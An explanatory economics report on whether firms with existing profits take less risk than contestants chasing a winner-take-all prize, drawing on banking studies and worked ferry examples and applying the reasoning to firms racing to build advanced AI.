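# Winner-take-all prizes and risk-taking when profits come from the risky activity

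## Rents, prizes and two kinds of risk

In economics, a rent is profit beyond what a firm needs to stay in business. Rents usually come from market power or a scarce advantage that rivals cannot copy. Economists have long argued that firms with rents behave more safely than firms that barely break even, because a reckless firm can lose its business and its future rents. The best-known version of this argument concerns banks. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tested whether competition had made banks riskier by reducing the value of their charters.

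The argument that rents make a firm careful depends on the firm already having the rent. In a race, the rent is a prize that only the winner gets. If speed or daring improves the chance of winning, a prize of the same size may make contestants careless. Much of the recent writing on this problem concerns companies racing to build advanced AI, but the reasoning applies equally to athletes, fund managers and scientists.

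### Why firms with more to lose might be safer

Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1996) argued in *Banks with Something to Lose* that a bank that expects large future profits has much to lose if a risky strategy ends in insolvency. They expected such a bank to hold more capital than regulators require, to spread its loans more widely, and to use derivatives for hedging rather than speculation.

The same idea appears outside banking. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, considered a firm whose customers cannot judge quality before they buy. The firm can cheat once by selling shoddy goods at the price of good ones. Klein and Leffler assumed the harshest punishment the market allows, in which every customer hears of the fraud at once and never pays that firm for quality again. The firm still cheats at a fully competitive price, because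 that price only just covers its costs and it loses nothing by losing future sales. It stays honest only if it earns a continuing rent whose present value exceeds the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler trace the idea to Adam Smith, who observed that goldsmiths earned high wages because their customers trusted them with precious metals.

Suppose a ferry company holds the only licence for a crossing. It takes in $12 million a year and needs $10 million to cover its costs, including the return its investors could earn elsewhere. The other $2 million is rent. The company's franchise value, called charter value in older banking papers, is the present value of all the rents it expects if it stays in business. If the licence never expires and the discount rate is 5 percent, that is $2 million divided by 0.05, or $40 million.

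Suppose the company is considering skipping a hull inspection. This would save $1 million but carry a 5 percent chance of an accident that would make it lose its licence. We can compare the two options by their expected payoffs, the sum of each possible result multiplied by its probability. Inspecting leaves the company with $40 million. Skipping leaves it with 0.95 × 40 + 1, or $39 million, so it inspects. A company with a franchise value of only $10 million would skip, since 0.95 × 10 + 1 is $10.5 million. As the claim predicts, the company with the higher franchise value is more careful.

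The arithmetic works because three things are true of the ferry company:

- It earns the rent whether or not it takes the risk.
- A bad outcome destroys the rent.
- The company itself bears that loss, and can avoid it by holding back.

A rent of this sort, which the firm has anyway and loses if the risk goes wrong, is an existing rent.

Any of these premises can fail. If the government always lets the ferry company keep its licence after an accident, the franchise value deters no risk-taking, however large it is. The argument requires that owners can lose the franchise after a bad outcome. In the early banking models, as Suarez (1994) points out in *Closure Rules, Market Power*, shareholders keep the charter only while the bank is solvent.

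The premise that the firm bears the loss can fail in two ways. First, the firm may bear only a fraction of the harm. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model firms that choose between releasing an AI system early and testing it for longer. A firm whose system causes a catastrophe pays, through liability, for only part of the damage. When weighing the risk, such a firm counts only its own losses, however much the accident would harm others.

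A firm may also lose its rents through another firm's accident. A disaster risk that one contestant creates and all of them suffer is called a shared hazard. Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that a catastrophe at any AI developer wipes out what every developer stands to gain, so each developer counts only its own share of the danger its speed adds. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals deciding when to deploy. In this model, the loss from a catastrophe enters both rivals' payoffs identically, so it drops out of the comparison between going first and waiting, and a bigger catastrophe deters neither of them.

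Tan's result is the more extreme because Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given. When a firm's own restraint lowers the total danger, as in Li Gan's model, the firm still benefits from holding back, though less than the group as a whole does. Wioletta Dziuda, a co-author of another model of the AI race, explained the intuition behind both papers in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*: a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

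### What changes when the rent is a prize

In a variant of the crossing example, the government has not yet granted the licence. Two companies are preparing to serve the route, and whichever opens first gets the licence. The licence, still worth $40 million, is now a prize. The loser gets nothing, so the contest is winner-take-all. If the government had instead promised the loser a smaller crossing worth $15 million, the payoff gap, which is the difference between what the winner and a surviving loser receive, would be $25 million.

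Skipping the inspection lets a company open sooner. Suppose this raises its chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent, with the same 5 percent chance as before that an accident closes the line for good. A company that inspects can expect 0.5 × 40, or $20 million. One that skips the inspection can expect 0.6 × 0.95 × 40, or $22.8 million, plus what it saves on the inspection. The contestant therefore does better by skipping the inspection, although the incumbent did better by inspecting with the same licence value and accident risk. The difference is that the incumbent already had the $40 million licence and could only lose it, while the contestant has no licence to lose until it wins one, and skipping the inspection makes winning more likely.

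Its rival can make the same calculation. If both skip the inspection, neither gains an edge, and each expects 0.5 × 0.95 × 40, or $19 million, which is less than the $20 million each would expect if both inspected. But neither would gain by going back to inspecting alone, because its chance of winning would fall to 40 percent and its expected payoff to $16 million. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no contestant gains by changing only its own. An equilibrium isn't necessarily good for the people in it, and this one is bad for both companies and for the passengers.

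Demsetz and colleagues describe an imaginary bank, FirstRisk, that starts on one side of this line and ends on the other. It begins with little capital and little or no franchise value. It lends to a risky technology start-up because its owners will earn large profits if the loan succeeds and lose very little if it fails. The start-up becomes the leader of its industry, and the lending relationship becomes a steady source of profit. From then on, the owners avoid risky loans and build up capital. The story shows, as Demsetz and colleagues intend, that franchise value makes banks careful. But FirstRisk got its franchise value from a risky loan, which it made in the hope of large profits.

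*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models only the earlier half of such a story. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how much safety to give up for speed. If a team wins safely, it gets a payoff of 1 and the losers get 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much they mind losing. A disaster gives a payoff of 0. In this report's terms, *e* is the payoff gap, and the contest is winner-take-all when *e* = 1. No team earns anything during the race, so none has an existing rent to protect.

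The temptation to cut safety also depends on decisiveness, which is how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and µ. When the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by roughly the size of the cut divided by µ. A cut of 0.05 raises it by about ten percentage points if µ is 0.5, but only about two and a half if µ is 2, because differences in capability then far outweigh the lead gained by cutting safety.

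Most later writers call the finish line of this race artificial general intelligence, or AGI. UChicago News defines it as systems that could perform a wide range of cognitive tasks at or beyond human levels, but the term is used loosely. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman both said that AGI was here. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither offered a definition or a test. The argument about prizes depends on whether firms still expect a large reward for reaching the next level of capability before their rivals do, and the label matters little to it.

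Real contests rarely offer only a final prize, as the one in *Racing to the Precipice* does. In *To regulate or not* (2019), another model of an AI race, the fastest developer collects a small benefit in each round and a far larger one at the end, and an unsafe developer that has a disaster loses what it has accumulated. Such a firm has to weigh protecting its accumulated benefits against pursuing the final prize. Which matters more to its behaviour depends on their relative size and on how much faster the firm can move by taking the risk.

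### Present business and future opportunities

The usual measure of how much a firm has to lose is a version of Tobin's Q, the ratio of a firm's market value to the cost of replacing its assets. Demsetz and colleagues give the example of a bank whose assets have a market value of $520 million and would cost $500 million to replace. Its franchise value is the $20 million difference, and its Q is 1.04.

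But what is the $20 million made of? Jie Gan (2004), in *Banking market structure and financial stability*, breaks down a bank's market value as

$$MV = BV + R + G + P$$

where *BV* is the book value of its assets, *R* the rents on business it already has, *G* the value of its opportunities for growth, and *P* the value of the government's guarantee to depositors. Only *R* and *G* are franchise value. The guarantee resembles an option to hand losses over to the insurer, and an option of that kind grows more valuable as the bank takes more risk. Two banks can both show a Q of 1.04, one because it has profitable customers it would hate to lose, the other because it is gambling with insured deposits. Even the definitions vary on this point: Thomson (1987) counted deposit guarantees as one component of the charter value of a thrift, the American type of savings bank that specialises in mortgages.

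This may partly explain why studies of banks disagree. De Nicolò (2025), in *Bank Risk-Taking and Bank Rents*, found that among American bank holding companies between 1995 and 2023, higher values of a standard measure predicted less capital and a greater risk of insolvency, the opposite of what the claim implies. De Nicolò also found that the measure rises with rents from both pricing power and government guarantees.

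The growth term *G* raises a separate difficulty, which matters more for races. Hughes, Mester and Moon summarise a 1984 model by Alan Marcus in which banks with valuable investment opportunities play safe to protect their charters, while banks with poor ones take risks at the insurer's expense. The opportunities in that model come to any bank that survives, whereas a firm in a race may have valuable opportunities that come to it only if it wins. Investors will pay for those too, so shares bought in expectation of such rewards are partly a bet on a prize. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that put the whole market for generative AI at just $3 billion in 2023, when many companies were making large investments in expectation of much later rewards.

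So a high share price is weak evidence that a firm will be careful. It is still some evidence, because a firm in a race also has something to lose. Each of the careful ferry companies, for example, had an expected payoff of $20 million before either had carried a passenger. But unlike an incumbent with a secure licence, a firm in a race can raise the value of its position by going faster.

### Spread risk and disaster risk

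"Risk" also has two meanings here. One is spread risk, a wider range of possible results, both good and bad. Suppose a racing driver on the usual tyres will finish five seconds behind the leader. An untested tyre has an even chance of making the car ten seconds faster or ten seconds slower over the race. The driver's average time stays the same, but the chance of winning rises from zero to one half. If only the winner gets paid, finishing fifteen seconds behind pays the same as finishing five seconds behind. The driver wants the spread itself, because there is no chance of winning without it.

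The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that an AI company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. A developer who skips a two-month safety test to release a product before a rival gains two months for certain, but also takes on disaster risk, the chance of an accident that destroys value for the firm alone or for everyone. The developer gains nothing from the risk itself and would gladly take the two months without it. An accident can also take the prize away from a developer who has won, whereas the slow tyre matters only in a race the driver would have lost anyway.

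(One choice can carry both kinds. If the untested tyre might also burst at speed, the driver faces disaster risk too, and so do the cars behind.)

Tournament theory, which economists developed to study pay and promotion, deals mostly with spread risk. In *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (2002), for instance, Hvide lets contestants choose both how hard they work and how widely their results vary, and finds that in equilibrium they take too much risk and put in little effort. Models of AI races deal mostly with disaster risk. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster gives every firm a payoff of zero. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that this amounts to assuming a disaster hurts all firms equally.

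Applying a result about one kind of risk to the other therefore requires a separate argument. Contestants may gamble on an untested tyre when a bad result carries no extra penalty, yet refuse any risk of wrecking the prize. A lead also affects the two kinds of risk-taking differently. A driver who is comfortably ahead has good reason to avoid spread, which can only bring the others back into contention, but a developer who is ahead still gains from cutting a test if the rival is close enough for two months to matter.

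## How existing profits restrain risk, and the evidence from banks

American deposit insurance worked well for most of its first fifty years and ran into serious trouble only in the early 1980s. Keeley was puzzled that the trouble hadn't come sooner. The insurer repaid depositors when a bank failed and charged every bank the same rate however it lent, so a bank could gamble with deposits, keep the winnings and leave the losses to the insurer. Keeley argued that banks had held back to protect their charters, until competition made the charters less valuable.

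Marcus's 1984 model had already set out the same trade-off formally. *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, 2000) reduces it to a single condition.

### The bank's choice between safe loans and a gamble

In each period of the model, a bank collects insured deposits and then chooses between a prudent asset and a gamble. The prudent asset returns α for certain. In the simplified version in Bizzotto's (2016) lecture notes, *Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000)*, the gamble returns γ with probability θ and otherwise nothing. The gamble pays more than the prudent asset when it succeeds but less on average, so γ > α > θγ. If it fails, the insurer repays the depositors and the regulator takes away the bank's licence.

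Let *r* be what the bank owes depositors on each dollar. A prudent bank earns α − *r* per period. A gambling bank expects θ(γ − *r*), because it pays its depositors only if it wins. If a dollar next period is worth δ today, a bank that always plays safe has a franchise value of *V* = (α − *r*)/(1 − δ), counting the current period. It prefers the prudent asset as long as

$$\theta(\gamma - r) - (\alpha - r) \le (1-\theta)\,\delta V$$

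The left side is the extra profit the bank expects from gambling once. The right side is the chance that the gamble fails times the value of the rents the bank would have earned from the next period on.

Suppose a bank has $100 of deposits. Safe loans bring back $108 after a year. The gamble brings back $116 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise, an average of $104.40. If δ is 0.95, the bank's choice depends on how much interest it pays depositors.

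| Deposit rate | Yearly profit from safe loans | Franchise value | Gain from gambling once | Expected loss of future rents | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $5.00 | $100 | $6.70 | $9.50 | Safe loans |
| 4.4% | $3.60 | $72 | $6.84 | $6.84 | Indifferent |
| 6% | $2.00 | $40 | $7.00 | $3.80 | Gamble |

The gamble is worth $3.60 less than the safe loans on average. The bank that pays 3 percent on deposits still expects to gain $6.70 from it, because the insurer has a 10 percent chance of paying out $103. This gain is almost the same at every deposit rate in the table, but the franchise value falls by 60 percent as the deposit rate rises from 3 to 6 percent.

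The general formula for the rate at which the bank is indifferent is

$$\hat r = \delta\alpha + (1-\delta)\,\frac{\alpha-\theta\gamma}{1-\theta}$$

Whether banks bid the rate up that far depends on how readily depositors switch. With these numbers, banks stop short of 4.4 percent as long as a bank that paid one percentage point more than its rivals would increase its deposits by less than about 28 percent. If depositors switch more readily than that, there is no equilibrium in which every bank plays safe.

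In this model, the bank earns its rent by paying depositors less than its safe loans return. It can do this if depositors are slow to move their money, if the law caps deposit rates or if rivals cannot enter the market. It would earn the same $5 a year if the gamble did not exist. Profit from the gamble itself encourages the bank to take the risk. If a successful gamble brought back $119.50 instead of $116, the bank paying 3 percent would expect to gain $9.85 by gambling once, more than the $9.50 of future rents it would put at risk. It would therefore gamble, even though its franchise value from safe lending would still be $100.

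The same condition explains why capital is an imperfect substitute for rents. Regulators require owners to put their own money into a bank so that they share in its losses, but Hellmann and colleagues showed that the high cost of capital can undo the benefit. Suppose the owners of the bank paying 3 percent must add $10 of capital, which could earn 12 percent elsewhere. Having their own money at stake reduces their gain from gambling once by 36 cents. But it also costs them 40 cents a year, which lowers the franchise value by $8 and the expected loss of future rents from gambling by 76 cents. Because 76 cents is more than 36 cents, the owners are more tempted to gamble than before. This happens only when owners care enough about future profits, but a franchise also restrains those owners best.

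### American banks and Texas thrifts in the 1980s

Keeley tested the explanation on 85 large bank holding companies, the parent companies of American banks, between 1970 and 1986. Keeley measured risk by capital as a share of assets, at market value, and by the interest rate the companies paid on large certificates of deposit, since big depositors tend to demand higher rates from a shaky bank. Banks took more risk when their charters were worth less, which fits the timing of the trouble in the 1980s. But the timing alone can't show that competition caused the trouble, because interest rates also rose sharply in those years and wiped out much of the capital of thrifts, whose mortgages lost value.

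Demsetz and colleagues extended the test to 1986–94, using more than 100 publicly traded holding companies that owned a little under half of all American banking assets. They calculated Q at the start of each year and measured risk by how much each company's weekly stock returns varied during that year. Each additional percentage point of franchise value relative to assets was associated with about 3.6 percent less risk. By that estimate, a bank with a franchise value of 5 percent of assets was about 18 percent less risky than a similar bank with none. When they compared each bank only with itself in other years, the effect fell to about 2.9 percent per point.

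Banks with more franchise value held more capital and spread their loans more evenly across types of borrower. They did not lend less, either overall or to businesses. Most of the difference in risk remained after Demsetz and colleagues adjusted for capital, which suggests that these banks also chose safer portfolios.

Gan argued that tests of this kind can find a link between Q and risk even if no bank has changed what it does. When a bank's share price falls, its Q falls too, and share prices also tend to become more volatile after a fall. Measuring Q at the start of the year, as Demsetz and colleagues did, reduces this problem but may not remove it, since volatility often persists. Gan also noted that two earlier studies had found that the relationship depended on the years they looked at.

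Gan's own test used a natural experiment, in which an outside shock hits some firms and spares others. The Texas economy depended heavily on oil, and in 1986 the oil price collapsed. A new federal tax law that year also made property less attractive to investors. House prices in Houston fell by more than 30 percent between 1984 and 1987. Texas thrifts earned an average profit of 0.22 percent of assets in 1984 and made an average loss of 0.22 percent in 1986.

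In Marcus's model, whether a bank plays safe depends on its opportunities. The model predicts that once a bank's existing business earns no rents, the bank will take either as little risk as possible or as much as it can, which Gan calls a "bang-bang" strategy.

To see whether thrifts did this, Gan looked at two things that managers choose, direct investment in property development and the use of brokered deposits. Property development was a common way for Texas thrifts to gamble. Thrifts bought brokered deposits in bulk at high interest rates and had to put them into high-yielding assets to break even. Between 1984 and 1987, average direct property investment in Texas rose from 0.96 to 2.28 percent of assets, and brokered deposits rose from 3.96 to 7.68 percent. Neither changed much at thrifts outside Texas. Texas thrifts also came to differ more from one another. The gap in brokered deposits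 between thrifts at the 90th and 10th percentiles doubled from about 12 to 24 percent of assets, while elsewhere it stayed the same.

Gan then asked which thrifts had gambled. City thrifts got their franchise value mainly from having few competitors. Return on assets was about 1.2 percentage points lower in cities with three thrifts than in cities with one. Among city thrifts that survived to 1987, those with a predicted return one percentage point higher were about 32 percentage points less likely to have increased their property investments. The result for brokered deposits was in the same direction but weaker. Rural thrifts, which seem to have largely escaped the property crash, showed no such pattern.

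This is stronger evidence than the stock-market studies provide, because the thrifts did not cause the shock and Gan measured their franchise values before it came. But the setting was unusual, because Texas law let thrifts take on nearly as much risk as they wished and regulators never examined most of them between 1983 and 1985. Gan's results therefore show how well rents restrain a firm when almost nothing else does, and the effect may be smaller where supervisors pay attention.

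### Deposit profits and loan risk since the financial crisis

After the 2008 financial crisis, international rules called Basel III raised banks' capital requirements. In *Franchise Value Matters*, Kawamoto, Matsuda and colleagues (2023) studied loans to millions of small and medium-sized Japanese firms and identified borrowers who paid low interest rates given how weak their finances were. Banks with plenty of capital but low profits increased their lending to these borrowers more than banks with little capital did. If capital were enough to make banks careful, the better-capitalised banks should have been more cautious. Kawamoto and colleagues conclude that expected future profits now drive risk-taking more than capital does. That is plausible, but a well-capitalised bank also has more room to lend, and an unprofitable one has more reason to look for business.

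Data on 251 banks in 36 countries support the same link. In *Bank Regulation and Risk-Taking Incentives*, González found that stricter regulatory restrictions lowered banks' charter values and so made the banks more inclined to take risks. A government can therefore raise banks' rents by sheltering them from rivals, or reduce those rents by limiting what banks may do.

The most detailed recent evidence concerns deposits, which are also the source of the rent in the model of Hellmann and colleagues. When the central bank raises its interest rate, banks pass on only part of the rise to their depositors. Duque Gabriel, Li and Uppal (2025), in *The Deposit Franchise and the Risk-Taking Channel of Monetary Policy*, call this share the deposit beta. If the rate rises by one percentage point, a bank with a beta of 0.3 pays depositors 0.3 points more and its margin widens by 0.7 points, while the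 margin of a bank with a beta of 0.6 widens by only 0.4. In the paper's model, each bank weighs the higher interest on riskier loans against a greater chance of failing and losing its whole margin. A rate rise should therefore make both banks more careful, especially the low-beta bank, which now has more to lose.

They tested this on confidential Federal Reserve records of corporate loans at 24 large American bank holding companies from 2015 to 2024, about 4.9 million quarterly observations. They estimated each bank's beta from earlier years and measured risk by the bank's own estimate of the chance that a borrower would default within a year. After an unexpected rise of one percentage point in the central bank's rate, that estimate fell by nearly 0.08 percentage points on average, about a tenth of its usual level. It fell significantly more at low-beta banks, and the difference kept growing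 for two years.

To rule out differences in customers between low-beta and high-beta banks, Duque Gabriel and colleagues compared banks lending to the same firm in the same quarter. Two banks' estimates for the same firm can still differ because the banks judge it differently, even if neither has changed its lending. But the result also held when the researchers used loans that banks had actually written off, and high-beta banks shifted their overall portfolios towards riskier assets after rate rises. This looks like good evidence that large banks protect their deposit rents, although it concerns their response to interest rate changes and is weaker evidence on whether banks with larger rents are safer in general.

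Deposit rents can also make a bank fragile. *Deposit Franchise Runs* (Drechsler, Savov and colleagues, 2023) points out that the rent disappears if depositors leave, so uninsured depositors who fear a failure can cause one by withdrawing. Such runs are more likely when interest rates are high, because more of the bank's value then depends on depositors staying. A rate rise may therefore make a bank lend more carefully while also exposing it to a run.

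### The evidence that profitable banks are riskier

De Nicolò rejects the "franchise value hypothesis", the claim that rents make banks careful, because American banks with a higher Q were closer to insolvency even though they apparently had more to lose. The sample is large and covers nearly three decades, while that of Demsetz and colleagues covers nine years.

The pattern also appears outside the United States. In *Bank Risk and Bank Rents*, an earlier version of the study, De Nicolò and Zotova (2022) used data on 1,136 publicly traded banks in 25 advanced economies from 1985 to 2017. They measured each bank's distance to insolvency, roughly how far its assets could fall, relative to their normal fluctuations, before the bank failed. When Q was above about 1, the point at which investors value a bank above its assets, a higher Q predicted a shorter distance to insolvency.

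De Nicolò and Zotova offer two explanations. The first is that rents are too small. When they put realistic numbers into Marcus's model, franchise value restrained banks only if rents were implausibly high. In the worked example above, the bank needed a franchise value of at least $72 per $100 of deposits to resist the gamble at a deposit rate of 4.4 percent, whereas the average in the sample of Demsetz and colleagues was about $2 per $100 of assets. The example exaggerates the gap, since real banks have capital and usually recover something from bad loans. Still, a franchise worth 2 percent of assets can't deter a bank from gambles that would pass much larger losses to the insurer.

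In the second explanation, which comes from another of their models, a bank's managers divide their effort between earning rents and managing risk, and banks enter or leave the industry depending on how profitable it is. In the long run, larger rents or weaker competition lead to riskier banks. De Nicolò's later study found that banks with higher rents also had higher operating costs, as one would expect if comfortable profits let a bank become inefficient. The study doesn't directly show that these banks neglected risk.

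Both explanations are consistent with a bank having a reason to protect its rents. De Nicolò's models include that incentive as one of several forces that determine how risky a bank is.

John Boyd and Gianni De Nicolò had raised a different objection in 2005. Much of a bank's risk comes from what its borrowers do with the money, whereas the standard argument assumes that the bank chooses its own risk. A bank with market power charges borrowers more interest, which leaves them less profit from safe projects and more reason to gamble. Suppose a firm borrows $100 and can choose between a safe project that yields $112 and a risky one that yields $116 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. If it owes $105, the safe project leaves it $7 and the risky one $6.60 on average, so it chooses the safe one. If it owes $109, the safe project leaves it $3 and the risky one $4.20 on average, so it chooses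 the risky one. The bank's higher profit comes out of the borrower's margin, which gives the borrower the same kind of incentive to gamble as a bank with too little franchise value.

Competition between lenders could therefore make banks safer by lowering interest rates for borrowers. Using a broader model, De Nicolò and Lucchetta (*Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, 2011) found that perfect competition gives the lowest feasible bank risk if banks screen and monitor borrowers relatively efficiently, or become more efficient at it as they grow.

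### Why the studies might disagree

Part of the disagreement may come from the use of Q, which counts government guarantees along with franchise value. Studies by Gan and by Duque Gabriel and colleagues used earlier profits and deposit betas instead, and both found that rents restrained risk. But studies by Keeley and by Demsetz and colleagues also found restraint using Q, so measurement can't be the whole explanation.

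The shape of the relationship might also matter. Pathan, Haq and Williams (2016), in *Does skin in the game help?*, found a convex relation between franchise value and risk at large American bank holding companies, meaning that each further increase in franchise value reduces risk less and may eventually increase it. This would fit a study that finds restraint among banks with small franchises and the reverse among those with large ones. It fits less well with the turning point De Nicolò and Zotova found at a Q of about 1, because the average Q in Demsetz and colleagues' sample was already 1.02.

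The period seems more important. Keeley and Demsetz and colleagues studied years when American banks were losing decades-old protections. Limits on branches and on banking across state lines were disappearing, and the ceilings on deposit rates were gone by the mid-1980s. A bank with a high Q in those years quite likely still had a sheltered market. De Nicolò's data begin in 1995, just after Congress had allowed banks to operate nationwide. From then on, a high Q was less likely to reflect protection from local rivals and more likely to reflect something else, such as efficiency, growth prospects or guarantees. None of the studies described here tests this explanation directly, but it would explain why a high Q predicted caution before 1995 and risk afterwards.

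It would also mean that the source of a rent matters, not just its size. A wide margin on deposits gives a bank something to lose without making its borrowers riskier. A wide margin on loans can give it something to lose but also make its borrowers riskier. Martynova, Ratnovski and Vlahu (2014) argue in *Franchise value and risk-taking in modern banks* that some banks use a valuable franchise to borrow more and fund larger risks. A bank's Q combines all these effects. The two studies that isolate rents from deposits or a sheltered local market are by Gan and by Duque Gabriel and colleagues. They also come closest to observing banks' choices directly, and they give the best support for the claim that existing rents restrain risk.

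## When the profit is the reward for taking the risk

A firm can have both an existing rent to protect and a prize to pursue. The model below compares the strength of these two incentives. It is an illustration rather than a result from the literature.

### One firm with a rent and a prize

Suppose the ferry company with the $40 million licence also wants a second crossing, and the government will license whichever company opens a service there first. The company can open sooner by skipping inspections and crew training. Every shortcut raises the chance of a disaster that would close the company for good and make it lose both licences.

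Let *F* be the existing rent, *W* the prize and *h* the chance of disaster that the company accepts. Its chance of winning if there is no disaster is *p*(*h*), which rises with *h*. The company's expected payoff is

$$(1-h)\,\bigl(F + p(h)\,W\bigr)$$

A little more risk brings in (1 − *h*)*p*′(*h*)*W*, the value of the added chance of winning. It costs *F* + *p*(*h*)*W*, which is everything the company can expect to have if it avoids disaster. The company does best where the two are equal. Dividing both by *W* gives

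$$(1-h)\,p'(h) - p(h) = \frac{F}{W}$$

The chosen risk depends only on the ratio of the existing rent to the prize. As long as each increase in risk adds less speed than the last, the chosen risk rises as this ratio falls.

Suppose *p*(*h*) = √*h*. A 1 percent risk of disaster then gives a 10 percent chance of winning, and a 25 percent risk gives a 50 percent chance. If each licence is worth $40 million, a company that accepts a 4 percent risk expects 0.96 × (40 + 8), or $46.1 million. At 25 percent it expects 0.75 × (40 + 20), or $45 million. The best choice is a risk of 11 percent, at which the company expects $47.4 million.

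| Existing licence | Prize | *F*/*W* | Chosen risk if disaster destroys both | Chosen risk if disaster spares the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | $10 million | 4 | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| $40 million | $40 million | 1 | 11% | 25% |
| $40 million | $80 million | 1/2 | 19% | 100% |
| $40 million | $160 million | 1/4 | 25% | 100% |
| None | Any | 0 | 33% | 100% |

A firm accepts more risk when the prize is bigger and less when its existing rent is bigger. Doubling both leaves the risk unchanged, so a company with an $80 million licence chasing an $80 million prize accepts the same 11 percent risk as one with a $40 million licence chasing a $40 million prize. We can therefore infer little about a firm's caution from how much it has to lose unless we also know how much it hopes to win.

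If disaster destroys both licences, the risk never exceeds 33 percent, however large the prize. The company can't collect the prize if it has closed, so a very large prize also gives it a reason to avoid disaster. The ceiling depends on how much speed the company gains by taking risk. If each percentage point of risk added exactly one percentage point to its chance of winning, the ceiling would be 50 percent, but the company would take no risk until the prize was worth more than its existing licence.

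A company is more careful if it might win without taking shortcuts. Suppose its chance of winning is 25 percent without them, and taking them adds √*h*. Its expected share of the prize then restrains it just as an existing rent would, and the ceiling on *h* falls from 33 to 25 percent.

### When disaster spares the prize

The last column of the table describes a different kind of accident. Suppose the company speeds up by moving its experienced crew from the old crossing to the new one. An accident on the old crossing would cost it the old licence but leave its chance at the new one intact. The expected payoff becomes (1 − *h*)*F* + √*h* *W*, and the company chooses

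$$h = \left(\frac{W}{2F}\right)^2$$

When *W* reaches 2*F*, the company would accept the certain loss of its $40 million licence to be sure of one worth $80 million. The risk it will accept no longer has a ceiling, because the company no longer endangers the prize by pursuing it. When the prize is small, the kind of accident hardly matters, since nearly everything the company could lose is the old licence.

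The example leaves out how rivals respond. If another company also starts skipping inspections, the same shortcut may give the first company a smaller lead, and *p*(*h*) changes. Models of races between several firms account for this.

It also leaves out harm to passengers. Suppose a disaster would do $120 million of damage to other people and the company had to pay for all of it. The company would then behave as if its existing licence were worth $160 million instead of $40 million. With a $40 million prize, the ratio would rise from 1 to 4 and the chosen risk would fall from 11 to 1.4 percent. In practice, a company that has just lost both its licences may have nothing left to pay with.

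### How safe profits can fund a larger gamble

The formula treats the existing rent and the prize as separate amounts. In banking they can be linked, because a profitable bank can borrow more and so gamble with more money. Martynova, Ratnovski and Vlahu (2019), in *Bank profitability, leverage constraints, and risk-taking*, modelled a bank with a safe and profitable core business that it cannot expand, such as lending to customers it knows well. The bank can also invest in financial markets, borrowing as much as lenders allow. Only a bank that takes the risk can earn the profit from this investment, even though the model has no contest.

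The arithmetic is simplest in the 2014 version, where Martynova and colleagues assumed that lenders charge nothing extra for risk, as if they expected the government to protect them. Suppose two banks each have $100 in their core business. One earns $13.50 on it and the other earns $20. Both can also borrow to make an investment that earns 10 percent with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses everything. The investment loses money on average, but if a large enough investment fails, the bank goes bankrupt and its creditors take part of the loss.

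The gamble gives the owners a 10 percent chance of losing the core profit, however large the gamble is. The benefit grows with the size of the gamble, averaging 9 cents for every dollar invested. The less profitable bank would lose $1.35 of core profit on average, so it needs a gamble of at least $15 to make up for the loss. The more profitable bank would lose $2 on average and needs at least $22.22. So far, this is the usual argument that profits make a bank harder to tempt into gambling.

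In the model, a bank's owners can run off with a share of its assets, which limits how much the bank can borrow. Lenders stop lending at the point where the owners would make more from theft than from running the bank honestly. Suppose the owners can take 12 percent of the assets.

| | Less profitable bank | More profitable bank |
|---|---|---|
| Core profit | $13.50 | $20.00 |
| Smallest gamble worth taking | $15.00 | $22.22 |
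| Largest gamble it can fund | $5.00 | $200.00 |
| Profit if the largest gamble succeeds | $0.50 | $20.00 |

The less profitable bank can't borrow enough to make the gamble worthwhile, so it plays safe. The more profitable bank gambles with $200. Its existing profit is only about 50% larger than the other bank's, but the profit it can win by gambling is 40 times as large, so *F*/*W* falls from 27 for the less profitable bank to 1 for the more profitable one.

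This depends on how freely banks can borrow. If owners could run off with 18 percent of the assets, even the more profitable bank could borrow nothing for the gamble. In the 2019 version, the original creditors set their interest rate knowing that the bank may gamble later. They sometimes charge just enough to reduce how much more it can borrow and keep it from gambling. Banks therefore gamble in fewer cases, but higher core profits still widen the range of cases in which they do.

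### Profitable firms in the 2008 crisis

Martynova and colleagues wanted to explain why some very profitable firms had lost so much in 2008. One was the Swiss bank UBS, whose wealth management business earned a steady return of more than 30 percent on the capital allocated to it. In two years, UBS built up a large portfolio of credit default swaps, which insure against a borrower's default. It lost more than $50 billion in 2008 and needed a rescue. Before the crisis, it had run the world's largest trading floor, about the size of two football fields. Martynova and colleagues doubt that a bank with a weaker core business could have supported an operation of that size.

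The American bank Washington Mutual had profitable consumer and small-business operations. But it became one of the most aggressive mortgage lenders and lost $22 billion on subprime loans, which go to borrowers with weak credit. The insurer AIG had been one of only three American companies with the highest credit rating. In 2005 it began selling protection against defaults on securities backed by pools of loans, and in 2008 it lost more than $100 billion.

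The model also fits broader patterns in the crisis. The crisis mostly hit banks in advanced economies, where stronger legal protection for creditors and looser capital rules had made borrowing easier. Many banks had funded their expansion with repos, which are short-term loans secured on particular assets. Repo lenders get their money back before most other creditors, so they charge little for the risk, and the bank's existing creditors bear more of it. In the model, this kind of funding makes gambling more attractive and lets banks do it on a larger scale.

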